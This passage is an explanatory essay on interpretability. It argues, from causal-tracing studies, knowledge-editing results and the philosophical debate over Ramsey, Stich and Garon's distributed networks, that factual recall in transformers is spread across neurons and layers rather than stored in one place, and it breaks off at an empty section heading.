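# Evidence that factual recall in transformers is distributed rather than localized

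## How a transformer answers a factual question, and what "localized" and "distributed" mean

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "German". Researchers write this fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German) and say the model knows it if it completes the prompt correctly. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the answer has to come from the network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers disagree about whether a given fact is stored in a particular place among those weights. The dispute is older than these networks. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that a network with distributed storage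 has no separate state for each thing it knows.

### One prompt, layer by layer

The networks behind current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get a token each, while rarer names come apart: Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding table, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 of them in the largest GPT-2 model, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Leaving out normalization and constant terms, each layer does this to the vector at token position $i$:

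$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{after}} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\text{before}} + \mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{m}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $\mathbf{m}_i$ that of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The running vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the residual stream at that position, and each layer reads it and adds both contributions to it. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the philosopher Pierre Beckmann suggests picturing the residual stream as a row of sliders, one for each direction in the vector space. Each direction stands for some property, and attention heads and MLP layers push the sliders up or down.

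An attention head can move information from earlier positions to later ones, but not the reverse. At the final token, "is", a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version to the stream at "is". An MLP layer works on each position separately. In the Merkel prompt, the model has to produce the answer at "is", which comes after the name, so at least one head must carry information from the name to "is", whether that is the finished answer or only the raw material for it.

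After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "is" with a vector for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2) and turns the scores into probabilities. "German" gets the highest probability if the layers' additions have moved the vector at "is" far enough in the direction of the vector for "German".

### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Written out neuron by neuron, the layer is a sum:

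$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)\, \mathbf{v}_i$$

The product $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i$ is large when the input points the same way as $\mathbf{k}_i$, so neuron $i$ detects a pattern. It then adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this computation has almost the same equation as a "neural memory", an earlier design that compares a query with a set of keys and returns a blend of the values attached to them, except that the earlier design makes the match strengths add up to one. On this reading, a neuron whose key matches Angela Merkel could have a value that points towards "German", and the key and value together would store the fact.

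To see what real keys and values look like, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled 160 neurons. For each neuron, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows. They also checked whether the token each neuron's value vector favoured most was the word that actually followed its best-matching fragment. In the upper layers, this was true of up to 3.5% of neurons, a small minority but far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, it was almost never true.

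These findings do not show that each fact is stored in one neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When at least one neuron's top prediction matched the layer's, the predicted word was a stop word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. The study also examined patterns in running text and did not test whether the model could recall any particular fact.

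In newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, a neuron's activation is the product of two matches, $f(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) shows that the layer's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. Some of these neurons do not look up information. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes "depletion" neurons, which remove from the stream the direction that their gate detects.

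In a rival account, the embedding table stores the facts and the MLP layer holds none of them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small one-layer transformers on invented subjects and relations. Each subject's embedding became roughly the sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and the MLP layer picked out the attribute that the relation called for. When they froze the MLP layer and supplied suitable embeddings for an entirely new set of facts, it worked on those too, which a lookup table could not have done. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, since their experiments on pretrained ones are preliminary. A name of several tokens has no single entry in the embedding table, and they suggest that for such names the same structure may form at intermediate layers.

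### Three stages of recall

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) use the Merkel prompt as their running example and summarize the standard account of recall before criticizing it. In that account, early attention heads first combine the tokens of the name at its last token, the earliest position where the whole name is available, because heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. Early MLP layers then add many attributes of Merkel, perhaps including "German", to the stream at that position, a step called enrichment. Finally, later attention heads at "is", where information about the relation has by then arrived, extract the one attribute needed to complete the prompt.

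Most of the evidence for enrichment and extraction comes from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, who ran about 1,200 prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. To test for enrichment, they decoded the residual stream at the last name token as though it were the final layer's output, then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is loose because it counts any word that appears near the subject in Wikipedia as an attribute, and because decoding a middle layer as if it were the last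 only approximates what the vector encodes. These weaknesses don't as easily explain why removing the MLP outputs had a much larger effect than removing the attention outputs.

To study extraction, they blocked the final position from attending to the name, several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the combined output of the attention heads in at least one layer already had the model's answer as its top token. That answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the residual stream at the name, so the heads select the answer rather than just passing along whatever is most prominent there.

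Attention heads also store facts. In 30% of these extraction events in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a subject token to the correct attribute. So even in the study that did most to establish the three stages, facts were not stored only in MLP layers.

Later work suggests that the three stages are best read as a common route, in some models, for simple facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores chosen activations to see which bring the answer back. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, as expected, but early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A second test, which severed those attention layers, showed little effect. Choe and colleagues attributed this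 to the test itself and replaced it with a cruder one that zeroes the output, so the Qwen result is less secure than the rest. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that several mechanisms add up to produce an answer. For facts that change with time, such as who held an office in a given year, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identified two parallel routes. One runs through the subject's last token, and the other runs directly from the date to the final position. Most queries used both.

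### Four questions inside one word

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Either of these two properties can hold without the other. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this point by distinguishing representations that are merely extended over many units from those that are superposed, meaning that the same resources represent several things at once (LibreTexts, *Local versus Distributed Representations*). His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), treated superposition as the essential property. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah makes a related distinction in *Distributed Representations* (2023). A green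 square can activate one neuron for "green" and another for "square", which spreads the object over two neurons while each neuron keeps one clear meaning.

For facts in a transformer, "distributed" can be an answer to any of four questions:

- Is the fact spread over neurons, so that recall depends on many neurons in a layer and not on a handful?
- Is it spread over layers?
- Do facts share storage, so that the same weights help to hold many of them?
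- Is there redundancy, meaning more than one part or route that can supply the fact?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. A fact could depend on a thousand neurons, all in layer 5, or on two neurons in each of ten layers. Two facts could also depend on the same single neuron, in which case both would be localized and they would share storage.

Spread and redundancy are especially easy to confuse, but they lead to different results when an experimenter removes part of the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve neurons each add one point to "German", while the rest of the network gives "English" an 11.5-point lead. The fact is spread over twelve neurons but has no redundancy, because removing any one of them changes the answer to "English". If the network had twelve more such neurons, any twelve of the twenty-four would be enough, and removing any single one would not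 change the answer. Finding no effect from removing neurons one at a time therefore doesn't show that they play no part in recalling the fact, since it may be stored redundantly.

Facts can become tied together when they share storage, but not merely because each is spread out, as files on a computer disk show. When a disk has no single gap large enough for a file, the file system splits the file into fragments and puts them wherever there is room. A letter might occupy blocks 12, 407 and 9,310, with parts of other files in between. Each block still belongs to only one file, and an index records which blocks hold the letter, so a user can delete or rewrite it without changing any other file. A backup copy elsewhere on the disk adds redundancy but keeps the files separate. If the system instead saves space by keeping a single copy of a block that two files have in common, overwriting that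 block to change one file would also change the other.

A transformer's weights are not labeled by fact, so researchers need experiments to find out whether facts have their own weights. Sharing also comes in degrees, as van Gelder noted, and its effects depend on the patterns involved. Hinton and colleagues observed that a network can store several items in the same connections without interference if their activity patterns are orthogonal (at right angles, so that a cue for one item doesn't overlap with the others). However, such a network no longer generalizes automatically from one item to similar ones.

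### Stored facts and active ones

Anyone who claims that a fact is in a particular place in a model must also specify whether they mean the weights or the activations. The weights that let a model complete the Merkel prompt are still there when it is writing a soup recipe, whereas the vector at the last token of "Merkel" that leans towards "German" exists only while the model is processing that text. Beckmann connects this with philosophers' distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which the person is currently thinking. He suggests that associations in a model's weights correspond to dispositional beliefs and features active during a run to occurrent ones, but leaves working this out carefully for later.

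A fact can be spread across the weights that store it and still be compact in the activations when the model recalls it. For example, many neurons in several layers can each add a little to the residual stream and together produce one clean direction that represents "German". Activations also belong to a particular position in the sentence, such as the last name token, while an MLP layer applies the same weights at every position. Experiments that restore or block activations show where information appears and how it moves during a run, but identifying the weights that store it requires a further argument.

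The gap is widest in the networks that Hinton and colleagues described. They wrote that inactive patterns "do not exist anywhere". Only the connection strengths persist, and the network can use them to re-create a pattern when given a suitable cue. Because each connection helps to store many patterns, they held that nobody can point to the place where the memory of a particular item is stored.

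## Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that a distributed network has no separate stored facts

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked what networks like those Hinton and colleagues described would mean for the everyday idea of a belief. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple connected units, and folk psychology is the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They concluded that if human memory works like a certain kind of connectionist network, beliefs do not exist.

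The claim is conditional, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon did not try to show that the "if" part is true. They thought it was too early to tell whether such models of memory would succeed. A reader confident in the models could use the argument to conclude that beliefs don't exist, while a reader who found that conclusion absurd could use it to reject the models. Stich had made a similar suggestion in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on the connectionist Paul Smolensky. He thought Smolensky's project could have far more revolutionary consequences than Smolensky suggested.

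Eliminativism about something is the view that it does not exist, and showing that people are badly wrong about it is not enough to establish this. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, yet nobody says Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, is said not to exist because later chemistry contains nothing similar enough to be it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart and treated it as a matter of judgment. They therefore had to say what a belief is supposed to be like, and then show that nothing in the network comes close.

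### Three marks of a separate belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon say that people ordinarily think of beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meaning and that cause other beliefs and, eventually, behavior. They called this set of claims propositional modularity. "Functionally discrete" describes what a belief does and doesn't specify where it is physically located. Their examples give three ways to recognize a separate belief.

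Ramsey, Stich and Garon held that a person can gain or lose a single belief on its own. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They allowed that nobody could acquire this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that learning it may lead Henry to further conclusions, such as that the keys are not in his jacket. They claimed only that, with the background in place, it makes sense for this one belief to come or go while the rest stay the same.

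A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that knowledge in this inference.

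The remaining mark is that common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as a natural kind, a group with enough in common psychologically to support general laws. Philosophers call a predicate that can figure in such laws "projectable". Memory researchers rely on this assumption when they predict that subjects who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with some probability, remember it, however else the subjects differ.

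Semantic networks of the kind the psychologists Collins and Quillian used, an older type of memory model, have all three marks. Each proposition has its own node, linked to nodes for the concepts it involves. A modeler can delete one proposition without changing the others. A search through the network can also end without activating the node for "Cats have paws". An experimenter can look for the same marks in any trained network, including a language model, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon built a much smaller one.

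### Networks A and B

The argument covers only networks that meet three conditions. First, the network's representations must be "widely distributed", by which Ramsey and colleagues meant that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition among its units and weights. Second, its hidden units, the ones between input and output, must have no natural interpretation as symbols for things like dogs or fur. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described the numbers in such networks as corresponding to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. Third, its designers must intend it as a theory of cognition. An account of only how brain tissue runs a program that contains separate beliefs would be compatible with the existence of such beliefs.

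Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence enters as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. With inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ji}$ and a constant $b_j$ called a bias, hidden unit $j$ takes the value

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $f$ squashes the total into a fixed range. The output unit combines the four hidden values in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones using back propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true sentence and less than 0.1 for every false one. A few of the codes show how much the sentences overlap:

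| Sentence | Subject code | Predicate code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 | true |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

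The trained network generalized to sentences that were not in its training set. For example, it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon wrote that Network A has, in a clear sense, stored whether each of the sixteen sentences is true. But every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each helps to encode many sentences. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a role in an answer, because no distinct part or state of the network represents that sentence.

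They trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would store the extra fact as one extra node, but the differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and they could not match any of them to the added sentence. Adding or dropping a few more sentences would produce yet another network, as different from these two as they are from each other. All such networks would represent the fact that dogs have fur, but no feature of their weights would identify them as a group. People who believe that dogs have fur share a belief in the common-sense view, but the networks are "a chaotically disjunctive set" in connectionist terms.

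The comparison is weaker than it looks. Training normally starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same sentences would usually differ in many places. Unless Networks A and B began from the same weights, some of their differences are unrelated to the added fact about fish and eggs. Even with the same starting weights, the comparison shows what back propagation changed, which may be far more than a network needs to change to learn one more fact.

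In the sentence codes, the first two predicate inputs are off in all sixteen original sentences and on for "eggs". Since an input of zero adds nothing to any hidden unit, the eight weights leading out of those two inputs have no effect on the original answers. An engineer could set only those eight weights so that "Fish have eggs" produced exactly the same hidden values as "Fish have gills", which Network A classifies as true. Matching it to "Fish have legs" instead would make the network classify it as false. Neither change would affect the other sixteen answers, so this one fact can be added or removed on its own, as Henry's belief can.

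The same method fails for "Dogs have fur", whose code equals the code for "Dogs have paws" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Cats have paws". If a change to the weights into the hidden layer doesn't alter the totals for those three sentences, it can't alter the total for "Dogs have fur" either. These facts share storage, though a looser edit might still flip one answer while keeping the others on the right side of the threshold. So even in one tiny network, some facts can be easier to separate than others, depending on how the inputs overlap as well as on how widely the network spreads its information.

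Network A is also poorly suited to testing whether a belief can be active or idle. It judges one sentence at a time and never draws a conclusion from two stored facts, so it has no counterpart to Clouseau's inference. It therefore provides no evidence about whether a network that did reason from stored facts would route them separately.

### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Some critics objected that such tiny networks are not serious models of memory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others doubted that they would scale from a dozen or so propositions to many thousands. Other critics pointed out that a person can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas these networks need massive retraining to take in one new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that if such networks can't model human memory, the "if" part of their claim is false and the claim as a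 whole remains true. This reply is logically sound, but it makes the argument irrelevant to any memory that works differently.

A more serious objection was that the weights of Network A might contain a functionally discrete code that nobody had noticed on casual inspection. Ramsey, Stich and Garon gave the example of sentences in a word processor, where one sentence can be scattered over memory and still be erased without erasing the others.

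Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling this out, and that if someone discovered such a code, their argument "would be seriously undermined". They put the burden on critics to show that a hidden code was likely, not merely possible. That was reasonable in 1990, when nobody had found one, but their case still depends on nobody finding one. Someone who reads the weights and finds no separate code has learned little about whether a well-chosen change could remove one fact, as the eight "eggs" weights illustrate.

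Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though few were thinking about it a minute ago. An activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. A network also has at most one such pattern at a time, whereas a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once.

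The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson next suggested identifying the belief with the network's disposition to produce that pattern. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby, and Network A is disposed to produce the pattern for "Dogs have fur" even when it is not processing that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues argued that these dispositions cannot be active or idle independently of one another. While the network responds to one sentence, it is also disposed to respond to others, and they saw no way to say that one disposition contributed to the present response and another did not. Clouseau's belief about the hotel can contribute or fail to contribute, so they concluded that a belief cannot be a disposition of this kind.

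This reply is stronger than the one about activation patterns because it doesn't depend on how long the state lasts. However, it works only if all the dispositions rest on the same weights. If two dispositions rested on different weights, an experimenter could disable one set, see whether the response changed, and so tell which disposition was at work.

### Does common sense require separate parts?

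In the 1990s, several philosophers argued that the problem was what Ramsey, Stich and Garon required of a belief. Van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, described one view on which a belief is a discrete representational state inside the head, and a competing view, associated with Gilbert Ryle and Dennett, on which it is some function of behavior itself. On the behavioral view, Network A doesn't threaten the existence of beliefs, because no discovery about a creature's internal machinery could show that it has no beliefs if it behaves in the right way.

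Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the existence of beliefs while still treating them as inner causes. According to Egan, the 1990 argument concludes that the representation of a proposition causes nothing because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. This conclusion requires the further assumption that only a separate part can be a cause. The 1990 paper does not defend that assumption, and a pattern spread over many units can also have effects.

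Egan then granted the step for the sake of argument and claimed that the conclusion still would not follow. Molecular geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anemia. The chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry, but the gene can still have a distinct role in genetics. Beliefs could likewise be discrete in folk psychology even if the underlying network is not. As evidence that ordinary people assume no more than this, Egan cited developmental research showing that children can attribute beliefs to others by the age of six or seven, though nothing suggests that they have opinions about how the mind stores beliefs.

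Egan also argued that the point about standing beliefs counts against symbolic models. A person has more standing beliefs than such a model has data structures, so defenders of these models also treat most standing beliefs as dispositions. According to Egan, they have not explained how such a belief comes to take part in an inference.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that each belief must have its own piece of the network, but a weaker answer to the argument about Henry. Egan accepted that folk psychology is committed to something like gaining and losing beliefs one at a time, though often in clusters. For example, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. The gene comparison shows that a spread-out structure could have a separate role, but experiments are needed to show whether the facts in a given network have such roles.

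Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took the 1990 argument to assume that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They tried to refute this assumption by building a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one distributed representation can be added or deleted by itself.

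Ramsey replied that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. Part of this dispute is about the word "distributed". A fact that is spread over many weights but shares none of them would meet Forster and Saidel's requirement but not Ramsey's. The harder case, which would decide the matter, is a fact that shares its weights with others but can still be switched on or removed alone. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with his critics about natural kinds, and he set out what the original paper should have said instead.

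The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that storage in these networks is distributed and superposed, but thought it was still possible to identify which beliefs cause an action. Under his counterfactual test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, if someone sees a car crash and dials the emergency number, their belief that there was a crash caused the call, because they wouldn't have called without it. Their belief that cats have fur was not a cause, because they would have called even if they had never held it.

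In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answered Clark with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and never thought about the hotel. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief would then not count as a cause, even though it was one. The test fails whenever a second belief would have led to the same conclusion. Redundancy creates the same difficulty for experiments that remove parts of a network.

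Clark later took a more radical line in *Associative Engines*, rejecting the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. He largely accepted Dennett's view that a believer is anything whose behavior people can reliably predict by assuming it has sensible beliefs and desires. But he added that a believer must also be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept and be capable of conscious experience involving that concept. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, objected that his cat could not make such a judgment, yet members of his family would vigorously dispute that it has no beliefs. More importantly, he argued that what ordinary people assume about belief is an empirical question, which philosophers, himself included, had been trying to settle without empirical research. That criticism also applies to the Henry and Clouseau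 stories.

Smolensky suggested that connectionist models are related to traditional ones roughly as quantum mechanics is to classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues saw that this comparison might support keeping beliefs, since physicists arguably kept the old entities when they adopted the new theory. They preferred a comparison with caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, which physicists abandoned when they explained heat as molecular motion. Which comparison fits depends on whether anything in the network behaves enough like a belief, so neither can settle that question.

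By the time he answered Clark, Stich had lost confidence in the last step of the 1990 argument, which infers that beliefs do not exist if common sense is wrong about many of their features. Whether this follows depends on how a word like "belief" gets its reference. If it refers only to what fits nearly everything people say about beliefs, small errors are enough to show that beliefs do not exist, and the same reasoning would rule out most of what current science talks about. If it refers to whatever inner state people have been trying to describe, however inaccurately, almost no error is enough, and it becomes hard to explain why phlogiston was not simply oxygen. Stich came to think that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. His change of mind does not affect the narrower claim that a network of this kind does not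 keep its facts separate.

### Ramsey's later case against tacit representation

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) accepted that Network A stores information, though only holistically. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey doubted that its weights represent anything at all. As a graduate student in San Diego during the rise of connectionism there in the mid-1980s, he had asked how a network's nodes and connections were supposed to function as representations. People usually shrugged and asked what else they could be doing. He thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. His "job-description challenge" requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system.

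In the chapter *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey considered the idea that a system's dispositions embody knowledge that it represents only "tacitly". On this view, Network A's weights represent the fact that dogs have fur because they make the network answer "true" to that sentence. Ramsey replied that this describes a disposition, and that calling it a representation adds nothing. Many physical things have dispositions, and nobody says that the sugar cube represents its own dissolving. Grush (2008), reviewing *Representation Reconsidered*, summarizes the argument as two points: representations would be nearly everywhere if dispositions counted as representations, and an explanation that mentions only the disposition loses nothing. Ramsey was also unpersuaded by cluster analysis, which groups a network's hidden activation patterns by similarity. He thought it reveals a scheme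 of representation only to someone who already assumes that the hidden units represent.

A map or a simulation still meets his test for representation, because its parts stand in for parts of the world and a system can use them to work out something new. He thought traditional symbolic theories often describe inner models of this kind, but connectionist theories generally do not.

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez disputed that contrast in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (2009). One of Ramsey's examples of an inner model is a family tree with names and arrows, from which someone can infer relationships that nobody wrote down. They pointed out that Hinton had trained a network on such a problem in 1986. The network inferred family relationships it had not been given, and the relations among its hidden activation patterns mirrored those in the family. They argued that if mirroring the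 family's structure is enough for the drawn tree to represent the family, it should be enough for the network. Grush also objected that Ramsey had tied each kind of representation too closely to one kind of system, since symbolic programs can have tacit knowledge and non-symbolic systems can contain models.

These objections concern activation patterns and the structure of whole systems more than the weights behind one fact, so they mostly don't affect the narrower point about dispositions. Even so, the 2007 argument doesn't imply that facts lack separate states. A sugar cube's tendencies to dissolve and to shatter are both only dispositions, but one can still ask whether either could be changed without the other. Similarly, the engineer who sets the eight "eggs" weights changes Network A's response to one sentence and to none of the other sixteen, whether or not those weights count as a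 representation.

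## Evidence from causal tracing and from edits at the traced layers

Network A's sentence codes show which eight weights to set for the fact about fish and eggs. A language model has no such codes, so changing one fact first requires working out where to make the change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed causal tracing to find the place and ROME to make the change. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and concluded that factual recall is a localized computation in the model's middle MLP layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether an edit at that layer would work.

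### Tracing the Space Needle

Causal tracing runs one prompt through the model three times. Hase and colleagues give figures for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter records the activations at every token position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens. The other words still call for a city, but the model has lost most of the information about which landmark the sentence describes. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
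3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the noise again but overwrites the activations at one chosen place with their clean values. Everything after that place computes as normal from the mixture.

The indirect effect of the chosen place is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.4, for instance, its indirect effect would be 0.399 out of a possible 0.922. Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of the prompt, and averaging these maps over many facts shows which positions and layers tend to matter.

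Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring activations had the largest effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first effect is unsurprising because the model's output is computed from those activations. At the last subject token, restoring the residual stream after layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs around the same place brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

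They then restored a clean residual stream vector while holding the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean vector in a low layer therefore helps mainly because the MLP layers above it process it, and that processing is finished by the higher layers. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs instead produced no such pattern.

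From this they proposed much of what became the standard account of recall, in which middle MLP layers enrich the representation at the name's last token and attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. The proposal ties recall to one type of component, one range of layers and one token. They conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers, so the proposal does not give each fact its own layer. After Hase and colleagues published their results, the first author still described recall in the GPT models he studied as "a sparse, localizable computation" in MLP weights (Meng, 2024, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*).

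### What a trace measures

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so their published MLP results come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, restored windows of layers for the same reason, and Hase and colleagues used windows of five by default. Results from these windows don't isolate a single MLP layer. Restoring the residual stream at one layer doesn't isolate that layer either, because the vector there includes everything earlier layers added.

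Restoring one layer had a negligible effect and restoring ten had a large one, as one would expect if recall is spread over several layers. In an individual prompt, Meng and colleagues could usually find a run of ten layers, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, that nearly restored the original probability (23.6% on average, against 27.0% in the clean runs). The original evidence therefore pointed to a fairly wide band of layers. It did not address whether recall is spread over neurons, because each restoration replaced a layer's whole output vector.

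The window size also affects where facts appear to be located. Hase and colleagues found that the peaks of the traces moved towards the first and last layers as they shrank the window. They attribute this mainly to windows being cut off at the ends of the network. With a window of ten, a measurement labeled "layer 1" restores only layers 1 to 5, while one labeled "layer 5" restores layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers just below it.

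The traced layer also varies with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but two of them support a stronger conclusion than the paper draws. The layer-16 and layer-20 prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in the clean runs the model computes exactly the same vectors at the name in both prompts. Unless the random noise caused the four-layer difference, it must come from how the rest of the prompt uses those vectors, not from where the name's properties are stored.

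Sometimes the decisive token comes before the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues found that it was "Windows" when the prompt asked for the maker of Windows Media Player. When the prompt asked where Madame de Montesson died, it was apparently "Madame". The model completes this second prompt correctly, but it may have no stored fact about her and may be guessing from the French title.

Finally, restoring an activation can be enough to recover the answer in a corrupted run even if the model doesn't need that activation in a normal run, because other parts of the model may carry the same information.

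### Other model families

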